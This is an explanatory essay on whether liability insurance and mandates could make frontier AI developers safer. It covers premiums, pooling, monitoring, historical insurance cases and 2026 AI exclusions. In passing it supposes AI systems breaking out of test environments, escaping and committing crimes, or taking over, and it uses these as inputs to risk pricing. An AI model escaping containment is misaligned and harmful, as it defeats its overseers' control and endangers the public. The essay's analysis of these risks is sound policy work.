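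Still, a $25 million saving is five times what the same step would save an uninsured company worth $2 billion.

A careful developer and a reckless one would pay almost the same capital charge, about $800 million, so the charge works more like an entry fee. It would keep out companies that are short of money, including careful ones.

A looser rule on reserves would give the developer a much larger discount for reducing its risk. A common benchmark is to hold enough to cover any loss expected at least once in 250 years. At a 0.5% annual chance, the large accident happens once in 200 years on average, so the insurer must hold the full $10 billion. If the developer halves the chance, the accident happens once in 400 years and falls outside the benchmark. The insurer then needs to hold only $500 million, and the premium drops from $900 million to about $115 million. But the discount comes from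 holding only $500 million behind a promise to pay $10 billion, so the victims of a large accident would probably not get paid.

Pooling is a better way to lower the premium. Suppose one insurer sells this policy to ten developers whose accidents are independent. If it held $20 billion, enough for two large accidents in the same year, its chance of running out would be less than 1 in 50,000. Capital would cost each developer $160 million instead of $800 million, and the premium would fall to $260 million. A developer that halved its risk would still save $25 million, which would now be almost a tenth of its premium.

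But there are few frontier developers, and if one shared flaw could make all ten fail together, the insurer would need $100 billion and pooling would save nothing. Pooling AI accidents with unrelated risks such as hurricanes would help, as long as the AI policies were not so big that one claim could bankrupt the insurer.

### Setting the odds without past claims

Insurers usually predict future claims from past ones, but Trout and colleagues think AI changes too fast for that. The length of the tasks that AI agents can finish alone has been doubling about every four months. A claim can easily take a year to reach the people who set prices, and if that trend holds, agents will by then be able to finish tasks about eight times as long.

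An insurer that relied on old claims might charge too much for routine mistakes and too little for rare, serious ones. AIUC estimates that AI incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use of AI grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the data are noisy. Meanwhile, the worst incidents became more serious. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths.

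Trout and colleagues would use test results instead. They would multiply the cost of a failure by its probability and by how much the customer uses the system. Then they would adjust for the system's design, the industry, and the risk that many customers suffer the same failure at once, and add a profit margin.

Suppose testers run 10,000 simulated conversations with a customer service agent, and it wrongly gives a refund in five. If a wrong refund costs $200 and the agent will have two million conversations in the year, the insurer should expect 1,000 wrong refunds and $200,000 of losses. When the agent changes, the insurer can run the test again.

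An insurer can't learn from simulated conversations, however many it runs, how often a frontier model will help to cause a $10 billion disaster, so it would have to break the accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. If its engineers think there is a 5% chance this year that a system breaks out of its test environment, and a 10% chance that a breakout then does $10 billion of damage, the chance of such an accident this year is 0.5%.

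Small accidents and near misses can help an insurer estimate the 5%. Weil mentions a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and argues that a far worse accident would involve the same weakened safeguards and broken containment. The one in ten is mostly guesswork, and if it was badly wrong, people might not notice for decades.

Weil replies that an insurer does not need to know the exact odds, only to set a price at which it is willing to take the risk. The example partly supports this. If the true chance of the large accident was 1% instead of 0.5%, the insurer would have undercharged by $50 million on a $900 million premium, a shortfall it could survive. But investors who thought the odds might be much worse than that would want a return of more than 8%, and each extra percentage point would add $100 million to the premium.

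Risk estimates would improve if insurers and developers pooled their records of accidents and near misses. Insurers selling a new kind of policy usually keep their data to themselves, hoping to price better than their rivals. Trout and colleagues argue that this makes little sense when the data go stale within months, and propose a shared database with a standard format. They do not expect developers to report embarrassing near misses voluntarily, so they want governments to require reports of severe incidents. Removing names would protect a small business that reported a problem, but a detailed report from a frontier developer would probably still identify it because there are so few of them.

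### Would charging for uncertainty reward openness?

Weil argues that, for frontier AI, the extra premium insurers charge for a poorly understood risk would act as a tax on opacity. A developer could reduce it by letting outsiders examine its systems.

Suppose the insurer's experts cannot agree whether the chance of the large accident is 0.1% or 2%, and the insurer charges as if it were 1.5%. The expected loss from the large accident is then $150 million, instead of the $50 million it would be at 0.5%. A developer that could prove the chance was only 0.5% would save $100 million a year, four times what it would save by halving the risk, so in this example it gains much more from openness than from safety.

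Weil argues for this but doesn't measure it, and the argument works only if tests can resolve the uncertainty. Tests might show that a developer has good security. But if nobody can tell how a much more capable model will behave, every developer pays the extra charge, however open it is, and the charge becomes a tax on frontier AI in general. Some of the uncertainty is also legal, such as what a court will count as careless, and a developer can't reduce that by being more open.

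Secrecy might also be worth more than $100 million to a developer. Trout and colleagues accept that giving testers deep access raises worries about security and trade secrets, and a developer ahead of its rivals might gladly pay to avoid such access. Openness can also cost a developer money in court, because victims can use a written record of its weaknesses against it. A developer that knows its systems are worse than the insurer thinks has a reason to keep quiet, although a sensible insurer would treat silence as a bad sign.

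Competition could also remove the extra charge. Trout predicted in 2025 that uncertainty would push prices up, but that insurers competing for customers in a new market would push them back down. Weil's tax would therefore probably work best for ordinary failures that tests can measure, and where insurers are not competing hard for customers.

### Conditions, monitoring and reassessment

The terms of the $10 billion policy probably matter more than its price, because the price hardly changes. An insurer can refuse to cover a developer unless it takes precautions, such as restricting who can copy its models or protecting its agents against hidden instructions. If the law requires cover, a developer that loses it has to stop, which is a much bigger threat than an extra $25 million a year. Trout also points out that an insurer can insist on precautions even if it cannot price them.

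The insurer could also refuse to pay claims when the developer had broken a condition, but that would hurt the victims. A mandate could instead require the insurer to pay them and then recover the money from the developer. The mandate would also have to restrict exclusions, the kinds of harm a policy does not cover. Trout thinks insurers will almost certainly exclude catastrophes if the law lets them.

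Insurers can also leave the developer with some of the risk. Suppose the developer agreed to pay the first $500 million of any loss, which would cost it an average of $27.5 million a year. The insurer's expected payouts would fall by the same amount, and it would save another $40 million by holding less capital, so the premium would fall by $67.5 million. The developer would save money overall and would have a strong reason to prevent small accidents, even without the insurer watching. This works only if the developer can pay the $500 million.

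During the year, the insurer checks that the developer is keeping its promises. Trout and colleagues propose repeating the technical tests about every three months and auditing the whole company once a year. Each audit would have two rounds, with time in between to fix problems. A developer that didn't fix them would pay more or lose its cover at renewal.

Later, they hope, AI and cloud companies will automatically send insurers much of the information, including which model a customer uses, whether its safety filters are on, and how often they block something. This should work well for insuring a business that rents a model from OpenAI. But if the insurer is covering OpenAI itself, the information would come from the company it wants to check. The insurer would need its own inspectors inside the lab, or records from a cloud company.

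Some changes are too big to wait for the annual renewal, so the insurer assesses the risk again during the policy term, which is called re-underwriting. Weil's triggers for re-underwriting are a frontier training run, a release of weights and an unevaluated capability. Each makes the insurer's earlier information a poor guide to the risk. After a release of weights, for example, the developer no longer controls the model, so many of the policy's conditions stop being useful.

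An insurer would probably need to assess a new training run twice, first from the developer's plans and forecasts before it starts, and then by testing the trained model. If it assessed the run only afterwards, the developer would already have spent the money and would press hard for approval, and any accident during training would have happened under the old terms. The contract would also need a measurable definition of a new run, such as a threshold amount of computation, or developers would be tempted to describe large runs as routine updates.

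### After an accident

The first job after an accident is to stop it from getting worse. Trout and colleagues want insurers to keep specialists on call who can isolate an AI system or restore an earlier version. The insurer then decides whether the policy covers the loss and how much to pay.

This depends on good records. If an agent gives a customer disastrous advice, investigators can test the same request on the underlying model alone to see whether the fault came from the model or from the business that adapted it. The result may decide whose insurer pays. Without logs, the insurer has little evidence except the customer's account.

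The contract should also make clear what counts as one accident. Suppose a flaw in a model lets criminals break into 30 companies, each of which loses $500 million. If the $10 billion limit applies to each accident, the insurer pays $10 billion when the break-ins count as one accident and $15 billion when they count as 30. Billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI contracts should specify what ties claims together, such as a single faulty set of training data.

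A full investigation of a failure would look at how the developer trained and designed the system, what set off the failure, and what mistakes the agent made. It would also examine managers' decisions, including whether they ignored warnings from earlier tests. The insurer can use the findings to change its prices and conditions.

But insurers may not want to know which safeguards work. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that when insurers supply lawyers to oversee investigations of cyberattacks, the lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, in case the information comes up in a lawsuit. Insurers then can't learn this from their own claims.

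### Why cover might not make a developer safer

A liability insurer pays only when a lawsuit against the developer succeeds, so it can reduce claims by making the developer either safer or harder to sue. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to choose the second method where they can't measure the risk or tell which precautions work. An insurer might, for example, require symbolic safeguards that look good in court.

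Trout agrees that this is a danger, but thinks strict liability would reduce it. Under negligence, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered the whole industry would have a reason to keep standards low, because an improvement by one customer could make the others look careless. Trout prefers a single insurer, so strict liability is an important part of the plan. Even under strict liability, lawyers could argue about whether the AI had caused the harm. Insurers can also face lawsuits over the safety advice they give, which may discourage them from giving any.

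Another problem is adverse selection, which happens when a policy mostly attracts the riskiest customers. Suppose one developer has a 0.2% chance of the large accident and another has a 0.8% chance, but the insurer can't tell them apart. It charges each of them $50 million, based on the average chance of 0.5%. The careful developer's expected loss is only $20 million, so it pays $30 million too much and has a reason to leave. If it does, the insurer can expect to lose money on the other one. A mandate would keep the careful developer in the pool, but it would go on subsidizing the careless one, and neither could lower its premium by becoming safer.

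Insurers may also compete by charging too little. Trout expects this if a mandate requires only about $100 million of cover and allows many exclusions. Insurers would sell cheap policies to win customers and collect data, and would put off studying the risk until claims came in. Waiting for claims would be too expensive with a $10 billion policy, so Trout expects insurers to study large catastrophic risks much harder in advance.

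The people who set an insurer's prices might leave before a large accident shows that the prices were too low. If the chance of such an accident is 0.5% each year, there is a 95% chance that none happens in ten years, so a manager who charged far too little would probably look successful for the whole decade. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to demand minimum standards so that competition does not erode them.

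The most serious worry may be that insurers will know too little about the risks they cover. Schwarcz and Wolff note that cyber insurers mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a customer that improves its security often gets no discount. These insurers also keep their assessments light, because customers who dislike long inspections can go elsewhere. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI risk to be even harder to assess, because insurers have few experts and there is little agreement about which safeguards work.

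Some of this applies less to frontier developers. A detailed inspection is too expensive for a small business's cyber policy, but not for a policy that costs $900 million a year. Trout's industry contacts told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention. But a customer paying $900 million a year has a lot of power over its insurer, and could use it to resist inspections.

Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that crude prices can still do some good. If the premium depends on how much computing power a developer uses, a developer that expands has to pay more, even if the insurer knows nothing about its precautions. Trout thinks competition makes AI companies expand too fast as well as take too little care, and that the higher premium would slow their expansion. The effect might be small. For a developer that spent $20 billion a year on computing, a $900 million premium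 would add 4.5% to that cost.

Both sides want companies to be required to report more about their risks and safeguards, but they disagree about whether insurers could use that information to tell a careful developer from a careless one. In 2025 Trout admitted that nearly all the relevant expertise was inside the AI companies, and suggested that a mutual insurer could borrow engineers from its members, as the nuclear industry does. But developers may not want a competitor's staff examining an unreleased model, so the mutual would have to stop the engineers from taking what they learned back to their employers.

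## Have insurers made other dangerous activities safer?

Insurers have been inspecting and pricing dangerous activities for well over a century. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that private insurers sometimes collect better information about safety than governments do, and could give people better reasons to be careful. A requirement to insure reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions more than make up for moral hazard. It is hard to tell how much insurers have improved safety, because in most of the well-known successes, accidents fell after insurers got involved but a lot else changed at the same time.

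### Electricity and boilers

Electrical fires became more common as electric lighting spread through American cities in the 1880s. In 1893 insurers sent an engineer, William Merrill, to check the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair, and a year later he opened the business that became Underwriters Laboratories.

Trout explains why insurers will pay for this kind of work when their customers won't. People who make their houses harder to burn also protect their neighbours, but get nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers most of the street gets most of the benefit.

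It is hard to estimate how many fires the laboratory prevented, because manufacturers were learning to build better fuses anyway and cities were passing electrical codes. But the codes were partly the work of insurers, who helped write the national one.

In 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamboat, exploded and killed more than a thousand people. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the next year and sold factory owners inspections and insurance together. Its inspectors looked for corrosion and faulty safety valves, and an owner who ignored them could lose the policy. Owners had good reason to follow their advice, since an explosion could wreck the factory as well as kill workers.

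Boiler explosions became much rarer in the twentieth century, even though boilers ran at higher pressures. It is hard to tell how much insurers contributed, because steel had replaced iron and states had begun to regulate boilers. Massachusetts did so after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people in 1905. Comparing insured boilers with uninsured ones would not settle the question, because an insurer that turns away bad boilers will have a good record even if its inspectors never get anything fixed.

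### Car crashes and anesthesia

American car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. A few big insurers could organize a research institute, which hundreds of millions of drivers could hardly have done. Insurers also lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory. Trout credits insurers with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile driven over the twentieth century.

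Most of that fall in the death rate came too early for the institute to have caused it. For every 100 million miles Americans drove, about 15 people died in 1930, about 5 in 1960 and about 1.5 in 2000. The institute began publishing its best-known crash ratings only in 1995.

The ratings look useful. The institute's own researchers found that drivers of cars with its top rating in one frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the bottom rating. Manufacturers want good ratings because buyers look at them. Insurers improved safety by informing the public about cars, without having to change how their customers drove.

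Insurers helped make anesthesia safer mainly through their records. In the mid-1980s American anesthesiologists paid very high malpractice premiums. Their professional society asked insurers to open their files on finished claims, and in the Closed Claims Project volunteer doctors read thousands of them. The doctors found that many of the worst injuries happened because patients had not got enough oxygen, a pattern no single hospital had seen enough cases to notice. They thought better monitoring would have prevented many of these injuries.

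Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to sharply reduce deaths while making insurance easier to get. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that deaths from anesthesia had fallen from about two in 10,000 patients in the early 1980s to at most about one in 200,000, though other researchers think the drop was smaller.

The project deserves only some of the credit. Harvard's hospitals had adopted monitoring standards by 1986, before the project published its main findings, and drugs and training were improving too. In a randomized trial of about 20,000 surgical patients, a clip-on oxygen monitor caught far more cases of low oxygen but did not clearly reduce complications. The trial was too small to rule out a drop in deaths, which were already rare.

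### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the closest of these cases to frontier AI, because both industries have few companies and their worst accidents would be enormous. American utilities largely refused to build reactors until the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry liability cover and promised government money for damage beyond it. Insurers pooled their capital in what became American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which has a monopoly on some of the compulsory cover.

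ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adds a surcharge for the worse ones. Trout reports that ANI's scores agree fairly well with the federal regulator's findings and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. So ANI can apparently tell safer plants from less safe ones, which cyber insurers struggle to do with their customers. This does not show that the surcharges improved safety.

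Trout also thinks ANI judged the danger well. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the government's latest estimate was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of the accident record found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. American commercial nuclear power has had one major meltdown, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and one accident is too few to estimate a rate with much confidence. Premiums also have to cover the cost of capital, so a high premium may reflect an insurer's need for reserves, or its nervousness, rather than a good forecast.

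ANI was already insuring Three Mile Island when a reactor there melted down. Nobody knows whether there would have been more such accidents without ANI's inspections. Since 1975 the law had also made every operator share the cost of the largest accidents at other companies' plants. That does not seem to have been enough to make operators police one another, because they did not create an effective body to do so until after the meltdown.

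After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear operators set up two organizations. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer that covers operators' own losses, such as damage to the plant. An operator must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections now affect NEIL's premiums.

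INPO mostly relies on embarrassing executives by showing them how their plants compare with everybody else's. In one case where this failed, INPO passed damaging information about a company to the federal regulator, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Critical safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten, while the plants have produced more electricity. But the federal regulator also became much stricter after the accident, and it can close a plant. Trout accepts that this threat helps to keep the industry's own system working. INPO also put pressure on companies before its grades affected their insurance premiums, so a good part of the improvement may come from peer pressure. NEIL has an easier job than a liability insurer, because an operator whose reactor melts loses a plant worth billions of dollars whether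 or not anybody sues.

### Leaking tanks and abandoned wells

The best evidence that insurance can reduce harm comes from less famous cases in which researchers could compare companies under different rules.

American law requires the owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay for leaks. Some states ran funds that paid for the clean-up and charged every owner the same fee, whatever the condition of their tanks. When one state closed its fund, owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for old tanks that were likely to leak. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, whose 2011 study Trout cites, found that leaks fell by more than 20%, or about 3,000 leaks over eight years, because owners closed or replaced their worst tanks. This shows that insurers who price by risk prevent more leaks than a fund that doesn't, but not that they prevent more than having no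 insurance would.

Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of Texas oil and gas producers, which Trout also cites, is more directly relevant to a mandate. Small producers could drill a well, let it leak and go bankrupt instead of paying for the damage. In the early 2000s Texas began to require them to put up a bond, a financial guarantee that would cover it. About 6% of producers left the business almost immediately. They were mostly small and tended to have worse environmental records. Pollution fell after the rule took effect.

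Requiring companies to prove they could pay for harm reduced it, at least partly by driving out those that could not. An insurance mandate for frontier AI might likewise reduce harm by driving out small developers that could not pay, but it would not drive out Google.

Insurance may do little to reduce small, frequent spills. Trout cites one study in which insured companies seem to have started polluting more, and another that found only a weak improvement.

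### Drivers who have to be insured

Car insurance is the most familiar compulsory insurance, and requiring it may have increased traffic deaths. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when most states were making insurance compulsory. They used the new laws to estimate the effect of insurance, because the laws led some people to buy it for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the roads were. Simply comparing states with many and few uninsured drivers could have been misleading, since dangerous roads may themselves persuade people to insure. They also controlled for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

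Compulsory car insurance laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by about 2.4 percentage points, from a typical level of 13%. Traffic deaths rose by about 2% for each point the share fell. Cohen and Dehejia attribute this to moral hazard among newly insured drivers.

If that is right, a typical law should have raised deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia compared deaths directly before and after the laws, some methods showed an increase and others a decrease. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful, because they were now breaking the law and wanted to avoid the police. This may be true, but the 2% figure is still poorly supported, because their method, in its simplest form, divides a law's effect on deaths by its effect on the number of uninsured drivers, and the effect on deaths was unclear. Their data on uninsured drivers also begin only in 1976, when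 22 states already required insurance.

Cohen and Dehejia also found that deaths rose by about 6% in states with "no-fault" rules, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and are less able to sue the other driver. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, which covers 1982 to 1994, also links these rules to more deaths. But the US Department of Transportation (1984) found no evidence that they affected deaths or injuries. Neither did *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (2001), which looked at the 16 states that changed their rules in the early 1970s. Trout sometimes calls strict liability for AI developers "no-fault" too, but it would have the opposite effect, because the developer would be responsible for more of the harm.

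Later studies mostly find some moral hazard. *On the Road Again* compared 48 states from 1982 to 2006, a period in which ten of them raised the minimum cover required of drivers. A 1% higher minimum was associated with about 0.1% more deaths, so doubling the minimum would mean roughly 7% more. It also reviews studies of individual drivers. In Israel, where some people had car insurance through their employer, reducing what a driver paid for an accident by $100 raised the number of accidents by about 10%. An early study of French drivers found no significant effect, and a later one found an effect only among drivers with less than 15 years' experience.

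Car insurers can't tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone, but monitoring may be changing that. Trout describes a recent American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became about 30% safer.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance has existed for more than two decades, and Schwarcz and Wolff blame much of its poor record on a lack of data. The law did not require companies to report most attacks, and companies kept quiet to protect their reputations. Early policies therefore covered little except breaches of personal data, which state laws did require companies to disclose. Insurers later built up their own claims records, but attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many customers'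 premiums.

Trout views the same history more favorably. In 2017 the NotPetya malware caused about $3 billion of insured losses, but cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums that year. Losses rose in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic and the rush to work from home, and then returned to normal. Trout concludes that insurers have priced the risk well overall, though not for each customer.

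The 2017 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the cost of NotPetya did not fall on cyber insurers. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Cyber policies also exclude many of the worst attacks or cover them only up to a low limit, as Trout points out. An insurer can also profit steadily from customers who never become safer.

Cyber insurers seem to be improving. Trout reports that many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and that they have agreed to require a few controls, such as a second login step. An outsider can check these precautions. Schwarcz and Wolff would answer that questionnaires, at least, often don't show whether a customer has set up a control properly.

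### The dispute over AI

Schwarcz and Wolff do expect insurers to manage the risks of self-driving cars, because crashes are public and frequent enough for insurers to compile statistics. But other AI harms may go unrecognized. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware, for example, the victim's insurer may never learn that AI was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff also worry that if insurers fear a catastrophe and sell only small policies, some companies may ignore the risk of one altogether, even though they would be liable for it.

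They therefore prefer reporting rules to more liability. They praise California's SB 53, which requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. The law caps the penalty at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. They argue that if the government had required reports of cyberattacks 20 years earlier, insurers and everyone else would know more about which defences work.

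Trout also wants reporting rules, but thinks Schwarcz and Wolff hold insurers to an unfair standard, because a government agency would lack the same data. On rare disasters, Trout argues that insurers do well with dangers they know they are covering, even when the odds are uncertain, and badly with dangers they have not thought of. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Before the September 2001 attacks, insurers included terrorism in ordinary business policies for no extra charge.

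That is a good argument for making insurers name the AI disasters they cover. But life insurers could also learn from records of past epidemics, and no such records exist for AI takeovers.

In the December 2025 paper, Trout gives two conditions under which insurance should lower risk compared with having none. First, something must already be making companies too careless, or insurance can only make things worse. Second, the insurer must be willing and able to correct that problem.

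| Trout's condition | Do frontier developers meet it? |
|---|---|
| Competition discourages care | Yes. They are racing for customers, and rivals benefit from their safety research |
| The harm falls on outsiders, who can't protect themselves by buying something else | Yes for an AI that escapes and commits crimes, no for a chatbot's bad advice |
| Companies could not pay for the harm | Some start-ups could not. The giants could, up to tens of billions of dollars |
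| Managers underrate rare disasters | Probably, especially at start-ups |
| There are few customers, each worth a close inspection | Yes |
| The insurer could lose too much to sit and wait for claims | Only if the law requires large policies and forbids exclusions |
| The law makes clear who pays, with no need to prove carelessness | No |
| The danger comes from accidents more than from deliberate attacks | Partly. Criminals could misuse a model or steal it |
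| Old lessons stay useful | No. The technology changes within months |
| The insurer is a specialist, or better still a mutual | Not yet |
| One insurer, or a few, can keep the benefit of their safety work | Not yet |

So frontier developers have most of the problems that insurance might correct, but few of the arrangements that help an insurer correct them. Trout thinks the government could supply many of the missing arrangements. It would require only the leading developers to insure against named catastrophes, for perhaps $2 billion or more each. It would also bar "captives", insurers that cover only their parent company, which are a form of self-insurance.

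Few insurers would sell such policies willingly, so Trout hopes to steer the developers into a mutual. If they could not agree on one, the government could make insurers form a joint pool like ANI, which would charge more than a mutual. American law already exempts insurers from many competition rules, so rival developers could cooperate on safety through a mutual. However, the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit a developer.

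This plan would fix the insurance market, but it would not slow the technology down or stop thieves. Schwarcz and Wolff's strongest points are about rapid technological change and theft. Trout's examples do not really answer them, because reactor designs change over decades and boiler inspectors do not face people trying to outwit them.

### Where insurance worked

Most of the successful cases involved frequent losses. Faulty wiring burned down many buildings, and drivers crash every day, so insurers and researchers could see what was going wrong and whether a remedy helped. Trout argues that insurers have the most to offer on rare catastrophes, and cites fuel-tank leaks as an example. But if one state could avoid 3,000 leaks in eight years, leaks were not rare there. That leaves nuclear power as the main evidence that insurers can reduce the risk of rare disasters, and other people were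 also working hard to make reactors safer.

The precautions were also easy to measure. An inspector can see a corroded boiler plate and check the age of a fuel tank. Car insurance shows how much this matters. Insurers can test how well a car protects people, but for most of the industry's history they could not tell how carefully anyone was driving. The institute's ratings probably saved lives, while compulsory cover may have caused some deaths.

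Insurers also did better when they were few or worked together. They shared the cost of Underwriters Laboratories and the highway institute, so none paid for research that its rivals got free. ANI has no competitor for some of its cover, and NEIL belongs to its customers. Cyber insurers compete hard, which helps explain their light inspections. Fuel tanks are an exception, since private insurers reduced leaks by charging more for bad tanks.

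Finally, insured people usually still had something to lose from an accident. A boiler owner could lose a factory, and NEIL's members pay for one another's accidents. *On the Road Again* cites an estimate, from a study of a Portuguese insurer, that making drivers pay 20% of each claim would prevent about 1,500 accidents a year.

A law could set up a mutual insurer for frontier AI developers and make them pay part of every claim, but the insurer would not have a long record of AI catastrophes to learn from. Nuclear inspectors also have few disasters to study, so they watch for smaller failures, such as unexpected reactor shutdowns. An AI mutual could count how often a member's models break out of a test environment, or measure how long the member's staff take to notice a simulated theft. But nobody yet knows whether developers that do well on such measures are less likely to cause a disaster.

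## How much cover can be bought, and who pays for losses above it?

In late 2026, no developer could buy the $10 billion policy used in the earlier examples. Insurers that write AI-specific policies sell each customer at most about $50 million of cover, and the largest total reported for a frontier developer is about $300 million. If an accident cost more than the developer's cover, the developer would pay the excess until it ran out of money, and the victims would bear the rest. Several proposals would use money from the developer's rivals, bond investors or taxpayers to help pay for such losses.

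### What insurers sell

Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, a spokesman said in the Hindustan Times report. AIUC offers the same amount and Armilla, another specialist, offers $25 million, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, sponsored by Fathom.

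Munich Re's policy is closer to a warranty than to liability cover. The insurer and the customer agree how accurate a system should be, and the insurer pays if it does worse. If they agree that a mortgage-screening tool should get no more than 2% of applications wrong, a 5% error rate would trigger a payment. This protects a business from a bad product but does little for outsiders harmed by the product.

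The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, the best-known figure for a frontier developer. OpenAI may have bought more since. Around the same time, Anthropic drew on its own money to settle a copyright dispute for $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported cover. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI was considering setting aside money for claims from the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors.

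Both companies have reportedly looked at doing this through a captive, the kind of in-house insurer that Trout would bar. If OpenAI put $5 billion into a captive, that would be money victims could already have collected from OpenAI, though the captive would stop the company from spending it on chips.

Anthropic warned investors about the same shortage when it registered to sell shares in October 2026. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, it said that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to cover a catastrophic AI accident, and that it might fail to get cover for some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all. Companies list every danger they can think of in these filings because investors can sue over omissions, so the passage is not a forecast, but it agrees with what brokers and insurers report.

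Developers still buy the small policies, partly to reassure regulators and investors. Insurers often run simulated tests before covering a model, so even a $50 million policy is evidence that an outsider has examined the model and accepted some of the financial risk.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Most insurance against AI harm is in ordinary policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. Suppose a hotel has a general liability policy, and its AI agent wrongly tells a guest with a nut allergy that a dish is safe. The policy would probably pay, because nothing in it excludes the mistake, but the insurer never charged for the risk. Aon, a large insurance broker, estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is covered this way.

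Insurers may not know how much AI risk they have taken on. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing AI agents.

Silent cover can also fail when someone claims on it. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction.

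Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk, writes the policy wording that much of the industry uses, and it now offers three optional exclusions (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes cover for injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

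Verisk's exclusion forms define generative AI as any machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition covers a lot of software, and the harm need only "arise out of" it for the exclusion to apply. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and nothing else on the job. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer might refuse the claim. The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted an even broader exclusion, for any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because someone alleged that it used AI.

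It is unclear how many policies contain these clauses. Trades Coverage, a firm that sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 filings for generative AI exclusions across 49 states and the District of Columbia by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. But an insurer has to file in each state where it wants to use a clause, so one company can account for dozens of filings. CSIS counts more than 60 groups of insurers, and cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests.

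Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG, one of the companies that filed, adopts the standard forms automatically but has said it does not plan to use the exclusion. In November 2026, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* described the rollout as limited so far. The exclusions will probably spread as insurers renew their policies, and Verisk is considering another set for AI agents.

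In October 2026, Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, tried to stop insurers from excluding AI from their policies. Nick Studer, who runs its insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers that this would be a "backward step" for the industry, and that Marsh would advise clients to buy from somebody else. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports his reasoning that most AI risks are old risks in a new form, so it will be impossible to separate the AI from the other causes of an accident. If a lorry crashes on a route that an AI planned, for example, an insurer could argue that the crash arose out of AI.

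Marsh is paid to arrange cover, so it would prefer broad policies. But the argument is good for ordinary accidents, especially as Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said there had been very few AI claims to date. It is weaker for catastrophes. Trout and colleagues want insurers to exclude the AI catastrophes they are covering without knowing it, because people don't prepare for a loss they assume someone else will pay for. CSIS wants regulators to set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's did this for cyberattacks from 2019, and CSIS says the clarity helped turn cyber insurance into a real market.

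If an insurance mandate allowed such exclusions, a developer could comply by buying a general liability policy that would pay its victims almost nothing.

### Why the limits are so low

Insurers' biggest worry is correlated losses. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments.

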